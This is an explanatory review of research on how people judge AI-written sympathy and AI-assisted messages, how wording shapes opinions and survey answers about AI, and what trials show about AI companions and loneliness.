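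In a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), people who received replies felt more heard by those written by AI than by those written by humans, but less heard when they believed an AI was responding. When the replies were labelled accurately, these two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by both. Ovsyannikova and colleagues mention an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited about equally whether they thought they were talking to a person or a machine. In a longer conversation, people may think less about the label and more about what they are saying.

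One explanation for AI's good scores is that it has learned from a huge amount of human writing. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton compares this to averaging a crowd's guesses of a cow's weight, which cancels out individual errors. By this account, readers respond to a blend of what many people have said to comfort each other. They then rate it lower because no particular person is saying it to them.

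Most of these researchers assigned people a source, but Wenger and colleagues let participants choose between two decks of cards, one marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", and then gave them a reply that really came from the source they chose. In three of the four studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died, and in the last, they described events from their own lives.

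| Study | Participants | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) | AI's lead in perceived effort (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined suffering, online adults | 152 | 57% | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 2. Imagined suffering, college students | 196 | 58% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 3. Imagined good and bad events, selected human replies | 195 | 62% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 4. Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58% | 0.26 | 0.23 |

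The ratings column shows overall quality in Study 1 and empathy in the others. In every study, people chose humans somewhat more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern in the wider literature.

The preference for humans was not overwhelming, since choosing at random would give 50%. It also varied among participants. In Study 4, 48% chose a human for most of their experiences, 26% chose AI for most, and the rest split their choices evenly.

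The human replies came mainly from research assistants and online volunteers. AI had its smallest lead in Study 3, where the researchers used human replies selected for quality, some written by crisis responders. None of the studies compared AI with a friend, who might write a clumsier message but would remember the father.

### The belief that an AI cannot care back

People can think a chatbot is good company and still not want one as a companion. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined why in three studies in *Why Most Resist AI Companions*. Participants in the first study thought AI companions were better than human ones at what companies advertise, such as always being available and not judging. But they did not believe an AI could provide what makes a relationship valuable, such as mutual caring, and they did not regard a relationship with one as "true".

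In the second study, people described such relationships as one-sided because they thought AI could neither understand nor feel emotion. This goes further than the objection to AI sympathy, because friendship also involves being needed. A friend who comforts someone sometimes needs comforting too. A chatbot can ask about its user's day, but even if its replies improved, the user could not do anything for it in return.

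In the third study, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to an AI companion. Afterwards, the participants were more accepting of AI companions and thought them more capable, but still doubted that a relationship with one could have the deeper qualities. Some of the resistance therefore depends on how well the AI performs, and a good product can reduce it. The remainder resembles principled resistance, but it comes from a belief about what AI is, not necessarily a belief that using it is wrong. Someone who became convinced that an AI had feelings might drop the objection.

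A single session with an AI companion is a limited test of that belief, since becoming attached to a person also takes longer than one session. Some companion users in Elon's survey did regard AI as a friend.

### Apologies and love letters written with AI

When someone uses AI to write to a friend, the friend can judge the person who sent the message. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to imagine receiving a text message from John, with whom they had organised a neighbourhood event. John thanked them, apologised, boasted or blamed them. Some participants saw a note that AI had helped to write parts of the message. Everyone then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

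| Message | No AI note | With AI note |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The note made John seem less warm when he was nice, but made no significant difference when he was unpleasant. If people simply disliked anyone who used AI, his ratings should have fallen in all four rows. Khadpe and colleagues argue that readers learn less about the sender from a message written with AI, whether the news is good or bad.

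They had tested this idea more directly in an earlier study of 119 people. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person, and then a cold person, would be to write as John had. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of both. For example, ratings of 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one give a score of 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75, which is strong evidence that John is warm. A score of 0.5 means that the message is not evidence either way. John's apology scored 0.75 on average without the note and 0.50 with it, so readers learned nothing about his warmth from his apology once AI had helped. The score for his blaming message rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although that change could be due to chance.

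Participants most often guessed that John had used AI because he needed help finding the right words. Only a few thought he was lazy or didn't care about the person he was writing to, but participants did think he was less competent.

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies in which Scott Claessens, P. Veitch and Jim Everett found harsher judgements among 3,935 British participants. Across many kinds of task, participants thought worse of people who handed the work to AI, most of all for love letters, apologies and wedding vows. They saw people who used AI for these as lazier, less caring, less authentic and less trustworthy. They were far less critical of using AI for practical tasks such as writing computer code.

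The judgement held even when users finished the task themselves, had a good reason for using AI and were honest about it. So people can object to assistance as well as substitution if the task is personal enough. This helps explain why viewers disliked Google's fan letter and why readers found Marissa Mayer's use of Dazzle bleak, even though a parent was involved in both.

Readers' comments also suggest that effort matters. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), researchers told people what share of a text AI had written. More than a hundred comments concerned laziness or a lack of human effort. One reader thought less of the writer "as a person" after learning that AI had written 70% of the text.

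However, recipients can see the use of AI as a sign of effort. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI for advice on communicating with others. A few of them thought it insincere when someone else did the same, but most took it as a sign that the other person was working at the relationship. One participant, Kelly, discovered that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her. "It felt really warm," she said, and she almost cried.

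John's friends saw a finished message that AI had helped write, while Kelly saw that her mother had sought help because she wanted to be closer to her. People who use AI this way themselves are also likely to be more forgiving than the average recipient. Still, the interviews suggest that people's reactions depend on what they think the AI replaced. A husband who asks a chatbot how to apologise, thinks about the answer and then talks to his wife may have put in more effort than one who mumbles "sorry" without help.

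### A request from a coworker's ChatGPT

People also care about the source of a message when nobody needs comforting. Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, said that people at the company really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT, connected to the workplace messaging service Slack, asks them for help with a task, even if they would happily do the same work for the coworker (quoted in Willison, 2026). In his view, this reaction "reinforces how much people care about human relationships and helping each other".

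This is close to a source label experiment, because the task stays the same and only the asker changes. Unlike in the experiments on sympathy, the employee is giving help, so AI's inability to feel matters less. A person who helps a colleague can expect thanks, and perhaps a favour later. If ChatGPT asks instead, the colleague might never know who helped.

Employees also have practical reasons to dislike these requests. Writing a message takes a colleague a minute, which discourages unnecessary ones, while a program can send dozens. An employee may also suspect that ChatGPT could have done the task, or that its request doesn't match what the colleague needs. Brockman was describing his impression of one workplace and did not say how many people had complained, but as the president of an AI company he had little reason to exaggerate its staff's dislike of its product.

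### When people would rather hear from a machine

The belief that AI has no feelings can also make its help more welcome. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for work at a bookshop because of a traffic jam. Participants heard a recording of their supervisor being rude, wrote about how it felt, then listened to a message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but some believed it came from a coworker and others from an AI.

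Those who thought it came from an AI worried less about being judged (3.00 on average on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.45) and were less anxious (3.19 compared with 3.73). That is a *d* of 0.57 in favour of AI, larger than the effect in favour of humans that Rubin and colleagues found for empathy. In another study, AI had a similar advantage over a stranger at a support hotline.

Raveendhran and Foulk collected these data in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few participants had probably talked with a capable chatbot. But in a 2023 study, people who described a bad encounter from their own lives and received a live reply also felt less judged by AI. This fits what companion users told Elon's researchers about confiding in AI without fear of judgement.

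These findings are compatible with those of Rubin and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. A man who has embarrassed himself in front of his boss may mainly want nobody else to think badly of him, and an AI suits him because he doesn't think it forms opinions of people. If his mother has just died, he may instead want somebody to be sad with him.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

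Researchers have suggested several reasons why people value AI's words less. Each of them predicts something that an experiment could contradict.

| Explanation | Why AI's words would be worth less | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Nobody took any trouble over them | People prefer humans even when they think the AI tried harder |
| Shared feeling | AI cannot feel what the reader feels | The label matters just as much for replies that only show understanding |
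| Mutual care | AI cannot have a relationship in which each cares for the other | People prefer a human reply even from a stranger they will never meet |
| Authenticity | The words are not the sender's own | The label matters even when no person claims to have written the message |

Effort alone does not explain why people prefer empathy from humans. The Association for Psychological Science says that human empathy takes time, attention and emotional energy, and a chatbot's does not, but participants in all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. They still chose humans more often. Perhaps they judged effort by the length and polish of the reply, or answered as if the AI were a person. Effort does matter, because people who saw more of it in a reply also felt more heard, and in the second and third studies that link was stronger for human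 replies than for AI ones. Effort may matter more when it shows that a person thought the reader was worth it, which is also how Claessens and colleagues interpret their results on love letters.

Mutual care is a better explanation for people's resistance to AI companions than for the results of experiments on single messages. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that sympathy between people builds a relationship they can rely on later. But the supposed human in the study by Rubin and colleagues was an anonymous participant who would never need anything in return, and people still preferred that person's sympathy. They may have been applying a habit they learned with friends. Researchers could test this by checking whether people prefer human sympathy over AI sympathy more strongly when the human is a friend than when the human is a stranger.

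The authenticity explanation has the opposite weakness. It accounts well for the wedding vows and for John's apology, which is supposed to reveal what John thinks. It explains less when a chatbot replies under its own name, because nobody is presenting borrowed words as their own. Researchers could test this explanation by telling recipients that John had copied his apology from a greeting card or asked his sister to write it. If recipients thought as little of him as when he used AI, the problem would be that he hadn't written the apology himself, and AI would have little to do with it.

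Of these explanations, the lack of shared feeling is best supported by its test. The AI label lowered ratings of replies that expressed shared emotion but hardly affected ratings of those that showed only understanding. Festor and colleagues similarly found that the AI label made the author seem to share the reader's emotions less, while who actually wrote the words didn't affect that rating. But a lack of shared feeling can't explain the reaction to John, who presumably has feelings, or to ChatGPT's requests on Slack.

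There is probably no single reason. When an AI itself offers sympathy, people mainly doubt that it feels anything. When a person sends words written by AI, recipients wonder what the sender feels and whether the sender cared enough to make an effort. Some people may also give lower ratings to anything labeled as AI because they object to AI on moral grounds, however well it performs, and an average rating would not separate their responses from everyone else's.

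### Will the effect shrink as people get used to AI?

People may get used to AI's words, just as many stopped noticing online dating and telephone answering machines after first finding them off-putting. Festor and colleagues suggest that the weak label effect in their 2026 paper could reflect growing familiarity with friendly chatbots, but they did not test this. The effect was also stronger in their second experiment than in their first, which is more easily explained by the second experiment's clearer labels. Participants with a more positive attitude toward AI gave higher ratings, but accounting for this did not change the main results.

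The interviews in *From Content to Strategy* are better evidence for the familiarity argument, since most of those AI users did not mind receiving AI-assisted messages. But people who already liked the idea may have been more likely to start using AI. Wenger and colleagues cite earlier research in which good experiences with AI made people less averse to its advice.

Other evidence suggests that familiarity may not weaken the effect. Zhao's replication in late 2025 found no sign that it had shrunk since the original study. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion did not persuade participants that it could care about them. OpenAI's employees, who must be among the people most used to ChatGPT, still mind when a colleague uses it to ask them for a favour. Familiarity might even reduce some of AI's advantages. Raveendhran and Foulk found that AI benefits from low expectations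 because people are pleasantly surprised by how empathic it seems, but they warn that this benefit may fade with experience.

To settle the question, researchers would need to repeat one experiment every year or two with the same messages and a random sample of the public. The existing studies use different texts, labels and volunteers, so differences between their results could have many causes.

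The gap could also shrink because people come to value human messages less. Anat Perry, who led the research with Rubin, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere as people begin to assume that AI wrote all of them. A friend who spent an hour on a condolence letter would then get no more credit than one who spent ten seconds on a prompt, unless she wrote it by hand or visited.

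## How much does the wording of a pitch or a survey question change the answer?

In the experiments on sympathy, people rated the same message differently depending on whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Similarly, a company can call its chatbot a companion, an assistant or a tool, and a pollster can ask about AI with or without explaining what it is. A framing effect occurs when such a choice changes people's answers while the thing itself stays the same. Recent experiments suggest that wording alone has little effect on opinions of AI, and that telling people something new about it can have a larger effect.

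### Same facts, different words

Psychologists distinguish equivalence framing, which puts the same facts in different words, from emphasis framing, which stresses different facts. In an example of equivalence framing, a company could say that its app catches 98% of the events in a family's email or that it misses 2%. Both statements give parents the same information, so if more of them sign up after reading the first, the wording must be the reason.

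The company might instead stress that the app saves an hour a week, while a critic stresses that it reads every email from the school. Both claims can be true, but parents who hear the critic learn something the others don't, so it is sensible for them to change their minds. Only equivalence framing can show that wording by itself changes people's answers.

The clearest comparison of AI descriptions with and without human-like language comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited Americans online and gave each person seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbot technology or the systems that recommend videos and products. Some people read a version with human-like language, which mentioned how AI models "think and make the decisions they do," while others read a version with the same substance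 that mentioned "the mechanisms behind them." The researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a reading test, which left 718 people in this comparison.

Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether they would prefer an AI to a human teacher and whether AI would replace human interaction. Hou and colleagues compared the average change between the group that read human-like language and the group that read plain language on 13 measures. The evidence favoured no difference on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other.

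A further 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which gave them different facts as well as different words. Afterwards they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if reading changed opinions / probability of the data if it did not

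A factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in safety testing, though the second result is less secure because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading. Even for the alarming articles, the evidence favoured little or no change on the combined measure of whether AI would replace human workers and human interaction.

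The experiment took place in one session that lasted 38 minutes on average, so it can't rule out that people might gradually come to see AI differently after hearing for years that it "thinks" and "understands."

### Does the term "artificial intelligence" put buyers off?

In 2024, Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and their colleagues reported that using the term "artificial intelligence" in a product description can make people less willing to buy the product. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes one of their six experiments. Two groups read the same description of a smart television, except that only one group's version included the term. That group was less likely to say they would buy the television. Cicek thinks the term lowers emotional trust, and the effect was stronger for riskier purchases.

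The researchers also tried replacing the term instead of leaving it out. According to Fortune (2024), about 200 people saw products described as either "AI-powered" or "high tech." Futurism mentions another wording, "equipped with cutting-edge technologies."

In each of these comparisons, the two groups received different information. A shopper who reads "AI-powered" learns that the television contains AI and may wonder whether it will record conversations in the living room, while one who reads "high tech" learns almost nothing. The experiments show that mentioning AI can deter buyers, but those buyers may have disliked the AI itself and not just the term. The experiments were also run when far fewer Americans used chatbots.

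An older study came closer to isolating the effect of the term. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave 397 people one of ten names for decision-making software, such as "algorithm," "computer program," "robot" or "artificial intelligence," and no further information. The name affected how complex the software seemed. In a second study, 622 people read stories in which software made decisions such as whom to hire, and the name also affected how they evaluated the software, including how much they trusted it.

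Even these names are not exact synonyms, since "robot" suggests something with a body. But the results are a reason to be careful when comparing studies. Participants in the original experiments on algorithm aversion heard about a statistical model, and they might have reacted differently to an "AI" that made the same forecasts.

Two reports from November 2026 on labels for AI-made content have differing findings. In *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that people were less willing to buy food when a label said its picture was AI-generated. The researchers link this to how authentic the picture seemed, how much effort it seemed to have taken and how people thought the food might taste. The effect was larger for more expensive food.

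In a German experiment, by contrast, an AI label on a short nutrition text made little difference to readers' ratings (Hedrih, 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*). Only about 42% of those who read the labelled text recalled any mention of a source. A label can't affect readers who don't notice it, and Festor and colleagues had the same problem in their first experiment on breakup advice.

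Readers also learn something different from the label in each case. Nutrition advice can be correct whoever wrote it, but a picture of a meal is supposed to show what will be served, and an AI-generated picture may show a meal that nobody cooked. Diners who trust the picture less are responding to a relevant fact. Nordqvist also points out that these people only stated their intentions, so the results do not show how many would have ordered something else.

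### "Companion," "tool" or "machine"

The marketing professor Adam Alter blamed much of the Friend pendant's trouble on its name. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, but they measured people's beliefs about AI rather than their willingness to buy it.

In November 2024, 470 American adults watched either one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, but one presented large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as machines, one as tools and one as companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought these models had each of 40 mental capacities, which the researchers sorted into three groups.

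| Belief about language models, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like they are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video made language models seem more capable of thought and feeling, even when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video had mentioned. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in August 2025 with 604 new participants. But even after the companion video, the average rating for emotional capacities was near the bottom of the scale. If people avoid AI companions because they doubt that an AI can care about them, a few minutes of persuasion doesn't remove most of that doubt.

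People who watched the video presenting AI as a companion also trusted the models' answers less than those who watched the video presenting it as a tool (4.31 compared with 4.77). A company that calls its program a companion may therefore make it seem more human but less dependable. Seeming more human would not make up for the lost trust in a calendar app, but it might in a chatbot that people talk to when they are lonely.

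The videos had much less effect on behaviour. In the August 2025 study, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. They agreed with its answers between 74% and 77% of the time, whichever video they had watched. The one clear difference was that when Theta contradicted itself, participants who had watched the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants overall. Thinking of AI as a machine may make people more alert to its mistakes.

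These results are closer to emphasis framing than to equivalence framing, because the groups learned different things. Each video had one section the others lacked, on how language models work, what they are good for, or how they might serve as social partners.

In *CompanionSim* (2026), companion-like behaviour also had no significant effect on how human-like American participants found a chatbot or how much they trusted it emotionally. Women found companion-like chatbots less likable and less human-like, and trusted them less, while men's ratings showed no significant effect. The study changed the chatbots' behaviour rather than their description, so this is not a framing effect, but it suggests that companies can't fix a poor reception simply by making a product friendlier.

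### Describing a chatbot as caring

Descriptions may matter more once people start using a product. In an early experiment, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their colleagues told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot cared about them, had no motives, or would try to deceive them (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, 2023). Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. Each chatbot was the same whatever participants had been told about it.

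After about 30 minutes of conversation, 88% of those told that the chatbot was caring believed it was, and 79% of those told that it had no motives believed that. Only 44% of those told that it was manipulative believed it was. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the "caring" group also rated the chatbot's mental health advice more highly.

The description may have improved the conversation itself. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and it answered more warmly. This pattern grew stronger as they talked, and the description's effects were larger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. Someone who expects a chatbot to be kind could therefore have a better conversation than a sceptic using the same program.

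GPT-3 is now very old, and a newer experiment found a weaker effect. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum to talk for 15 minutes with Jackie, a character on the companion app Replika. Beforehand, half read that Jackie "thinks" and has a warm personality based on "deep mind and emotion." The others read that Jackie "computes" and simulates social functions without mind or emotion.

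Participants then rated Jackie's potential as a companion in two ways. The description made no clear difference to whether they thought Jackie could inspire or fulfil them, but those who had read about a mind gave higher ratings for connection, meaning a feeling of being together and in tune. Banks and Li report this difference as 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, but it works out to about 0.84 from their other statistics. Either way, both groups' average ratings for connection were below the middle of the scale.

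With 23 people in each group, the true effect could be much larger or close to zero. Participants may also not have absorbed the description, because when they described Jackie in their own words, the two groups' answers were about equally likely to suggest a mind. Only two participants regularly used an AI companion, so the results mostly concern newcomers.

Neither experiment tests wording alone. "It cares about you" and "it has no motives" are different claims about the chatbot, and at most one can be true. A company that advertises a chatbot as caring is asking customers to believe that the chatbot cares, which is why the New York law bars chatbots from suggesting to children that they have real emotions.

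Banks and Li, by contrast, worry that requiring companies to keep reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could spoil real support for people who benefit from it. *CompanionSim* offers some evidence that reminders have an effect, because participants liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots mentioned being AI. But a reminder that makes a chatbot less appealing doesn't necessarily harm users, since some may have liked it partly because they had forgotten it was AI.

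### Pew's changes of wording

Pollsters face a related problem when they compare surveys over time. An old question may become outdated, but if they rewrite it, they can't be sure whether a change in the results comes from a shift in public opinion or the new wording. Pew has changed three of its main questions about AI.

| Question | Earlier version | Later version | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
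| Concern about AI in daily life | Explained AI and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs" | No explanation; "artificial intelligence (AI)" | 37% more concerned (2021), 38% (2022) |
| How much people have heard about AI | Explained AI first | No explanation | 47% "a lot" (2025), 48% (2026) |
| Chatbot use | "Have you ever used" one, for people who had heard of chatbots | "Do you ever use" one, for everyone | 33% yes (2024), 49% (2026) |

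The change to the question about concern probably matters least, because nearly all of the rise that Pew Research Center (2026) reports came after it. The new wording may have lowered the concern measured in 2022 and so hidden a real increase, but in that case the true rise would be larger than the reported one.

Until 2025, Pew introduced its question about how much people have heard about AI by explaining that AI is "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do," such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the results with and without this introduction. They differ by one point, so dropping it seems to have made no difference.

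But the earlier trend suggests otherwise. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), the share who had heard a lot about AI rose seven points each time, from 26% to 33%, 40% and then 47%. In 2026, when Pew dropped the introduction, it rose by only one point. Awareness may have levelled off by then, or it may have kept growing while the shorter question produced fewer answers of "a lot," perhaps because the old introduction had reminded people of things they knew. The share who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026, which gives some support to the second explanation.

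The two changes probably have opposite effects on the reported share of chatbot users. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would answer yes to "Have you ever used" but might answer no to "Do you ever use", so the new wording should lower the figure. Asking everyone could raise it, because in 2024 Pew automatically counted the 28% who had heard nothing about chatbots as non-users.

Asking everyone can't explain the whole increase. In 2026, 13% had heard nothing about chatbots. Even if all of them had said yes, which is unlikely, removing them would leave 36%, still more than the 33% in 2024. Answers to a question that Pew did not change also support a real increase. The share of adults who think they interact with AI at least several times a day rose from 27% in August 2024 to 36% in February 2026.

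Gottfried and colleagues note the change in wording beneath their chart, but headlines about chatbot use rising "from 33% to 49%" usually omit it. Readers can trust that use rose, but the change in wording makes the exact size of the increase uncertain.

### What an introduction puts in people's minds

When a survey doesn't explain "AI", people decide for themselves what it means, and Pew's respondents most often thought of chatbots. Other researchers still explain the term. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at two Swedish universities, begins with the statement that AI can "guide self-driving cars, analyze medical data, and automate manufacturing."

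All three examples are accurate, and none involves friendship, children or advice about a marriage. Someone who has just read them might view AI more favourably than someone who has just read about a teenager's attachment to a chatbot. This would be emphasis framing, since both introductions would be true. Researchers can't avoid it by dropping the examples, because then some people think of ChatGPT and others think of killer robots.

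The answer choices can also frame a question. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of surveys about AI, cites a survey that presents AI as a trade-off between benefits and risks and leaves out other ways of thinking about it. Pew's question about concern and excitement is similar. A mother who finds AI useful at work but thinks it has no place in her son's bedroom can choose "equally concerned and excited," but she might not feel much of either.

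The widely varying estimates of AI companion use are mostly not a framing effect, since the pollsters counted different activities.

### Asking about replacing people and helping them

Pollsters could test the wording of such questions with a split sample, randomly assigning each half of a survey's respondents a different version. For example, one half could be asked whether AI should replace childcare workers, and the other half whether it should help them. A comparison between Friis and Riley's results on replacing therapists and Pew's results on any role for AI in mental health support is a poor test of wording, because the two surveys also differ in their samples and questions.

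Pew already splits its sample for other purposes. In February 2026, it asked one half about Claude, Copilot and Character.AI and the other half about Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. With about 2,500 people in each half, a difference of just over three percentage points between the answers to two versions of a question would be too large to attribute to chance.

"Replace" and "help" describe different arrangements, and a parent can reasonably want one and not the other, so a gap between the two would still not be a pure framing effect. Friis and Riley's description of a better and cheaper AI raised support for automation in the same way, by changing the supposed facts. To test the wording alone, a pollster would have to keep the arrangement the same. Both halves of the sample could read that an AI tells toddlers a story while their teacher prepares lunch, but one half would read that the AI is "helping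 the teacher" and the other that it is "taking over story time."

### A "second brain" and a podcast

Companies that sell family software choose their words carefully. The Straits Times describes apps such as Ollie and Fambot as a "second brain" for mothers, which suggests that the mother is still in charge and just remembers more. Sam Altman's idea for a podcast on the drive to school would use much the same information, including the family's calendar, yet people mocked it while the apps gained users.

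Altman's wording may not fully explain why people received his podcast idea differently from a calendar app, because the two products use similar data to do different things. A calendar app shows a mother that her son has soccer at four, and she decides whether to mention it, while the podcast gives the boy that information directly. Altman also hadn't called the podcast a friend or a companion. He presented it as a task for an AI agent, which is closer to how companies sell assistants.

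The two pitches also came from different people and reached different audiences, so their reception can't show how much the wording mattered. None of the framing experiments described above used a childcare tool. A test with parents would need four groups to vary what the product does separately from how the company describes it.

| What the program does with the family's calendar | "An assistant for your family" | "A companion for your family" |
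|---|---|---|
| Sends the parent a plan for the day | A | B |
| Makes a podcast for the children about their day | C | D |

Each letter stands for the percentage of parents in that group who would use the product. Researchers would assign parents to the groups at random and keep the price, the company and the data the same. They could then calculate three effects:

- Effect of function = (A + B)/2 − (C + D)/2
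- Effect of description = (A + C)/2 − (B + D)/2
- Interaction = (A − B) − (C − D)

Suppose A is 60%, B is 50%, C is 30% and D is 20%. Then what the product does changes acceptance by 30 points, and the description changes it by 10. The interaction is zero because the word "companion" lowers acceptance of both products equally. If "companion" put parents off the podcast but not the daily plan, the interaction would be negative with the formula used here. That would suggest that parents mind the word mainly when the software talks to their children.

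Researchers would need about 800 parents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of function or description. Detecting an interaction of the same size between the two would take about 3,100, because an interaction is the difference between two differences, each with its own random error. YouGov's surveys on AI and parenting each included perhaps 300 parents, far too few for either.

Researchers should also check that parents noticed the description, since many readers of the German nutrition text overlooked its label. If possible, they should measure what parents do. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a similarly structured experiment on a car-sales website in Asia. Over nine months, 152,634 users saw either no summary of customer reviews or one of six versions. Each version was either balanced or only positive, and carried an AI label, a human editor's label or no label.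 The researchers could then track whether users made an appointment with a dealer or bought a car.

A company that makes family software could do the same with sign-ups. Meta's StoryKit would suit such a test because it can deliver a story as text for a parent to read aloud or as an audiobook that needs no reader. Meta could offer each format to some parents as "help with story time" and to others as "a storyteller for your child," then see which combinations of format and description parents still used a month later.

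## Are the fears about AI companions borne out?

The main fear about AI companions is that using them for company makes people lonelier or leads them to see less of other people. In early studies, people usually felt less lonely just after talking to a chatbot, but weeks of daily conversations did not make them less lonely overall, and in the largest trial people became lonelier. Almost all the evidence comes from adults.

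### Why comparing users with non-users isn't enough

Lonely people have more reason to look for a chatbot to talk to, so when a survey such as Gallup's finds that users are lonelier than others, the gap combines two things:

gap between users and non-users = effect of using AI + gap that would exist anyway

A survey that only compares the loneliness of chatbot users and non-users can't show whether chatbots help or harm. Suppose users average 45 on a 100-point loneliness scale and non-users average 35. If users would have averaged 50 without a chatbot, it has helped them by 5 points, even though they are still lonelier than non-users. The survey would find the same 10-point gap if users would have averaged 40 and the chatbot had made them 5 points lonelier.

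In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to use the chatbot or not, so the groups should have been about equally lonely without it. Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time and let them choose whether to use a chatbot. These studies can show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to rise first, but something else in a person's life may be causing both.

### Relief after one conversation

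In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues describe an experiment from April 2023. Online workers spent 15 minutes chatting with a bot or a person, watching YouTube, or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness before and after. One group chatted with a bot that posed as a human, and the researchers kept only the participants who believed it.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Size of change (*d*) |
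|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 lower |
| Chatbot posing as a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 lower |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 lower |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 lower (could be chance) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15 higher |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as another person did. But that person was a stranger the researchers paid to chat, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a friend. The groups were also small, partly because about half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check, though the results held when the researchers included most of those who failed.

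The relief seems to depend on the bot being kind. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes a further experiment in which a warm, empathetic bot reduced loneliness the most, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it a little, and a useless one had no effect. One participant in the research said, "it feels really amazing to have someone (or something, I guess) listen."

Talking to a chatbot can also improve mood. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Rutledge, 2025) compared 334 people who talked to a chatbot with 193 who wrote journal entries on the same topics. The chatbot users were happier afterwards, particularly when the topic was painful, such as guilt or depression. The chatbot matched each person's tone but stayed somewhat more positive, and people's tone gradually became more like the chatbot's.

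De Freitas and colleagues also ran a longer trial, in which 314 people chatted with a bot for 15 minutes a day for a week and 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before each chat to 30.7 after it, a *d* of 0.20. But over the week, loneliness fell at least as quickly among people who never used the bot as among the chatbot users, perhaps because they felt cared for when asked about their feelings every day. There is no sign that the chatbot users started each new day less lonely than the others.

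Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Some of them may well have benefited, but the drop in loneliness alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused it.

### Trials lasting several weeks

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, relationships or social health, which includes a sense of belonging to a community.

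Some participants did think the chatbot had affected their dealings with other people. Those who most wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their social lives. The researchers asked for two ratings, one for social interactions and one for relationships with family and friends, from 1 (harmful) to 7 (helpful). They then measured how far each was from the neutral score of 4:

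size of impact = ( |*x*₁ − 4| + |*x*₂ − 4| ) / 2

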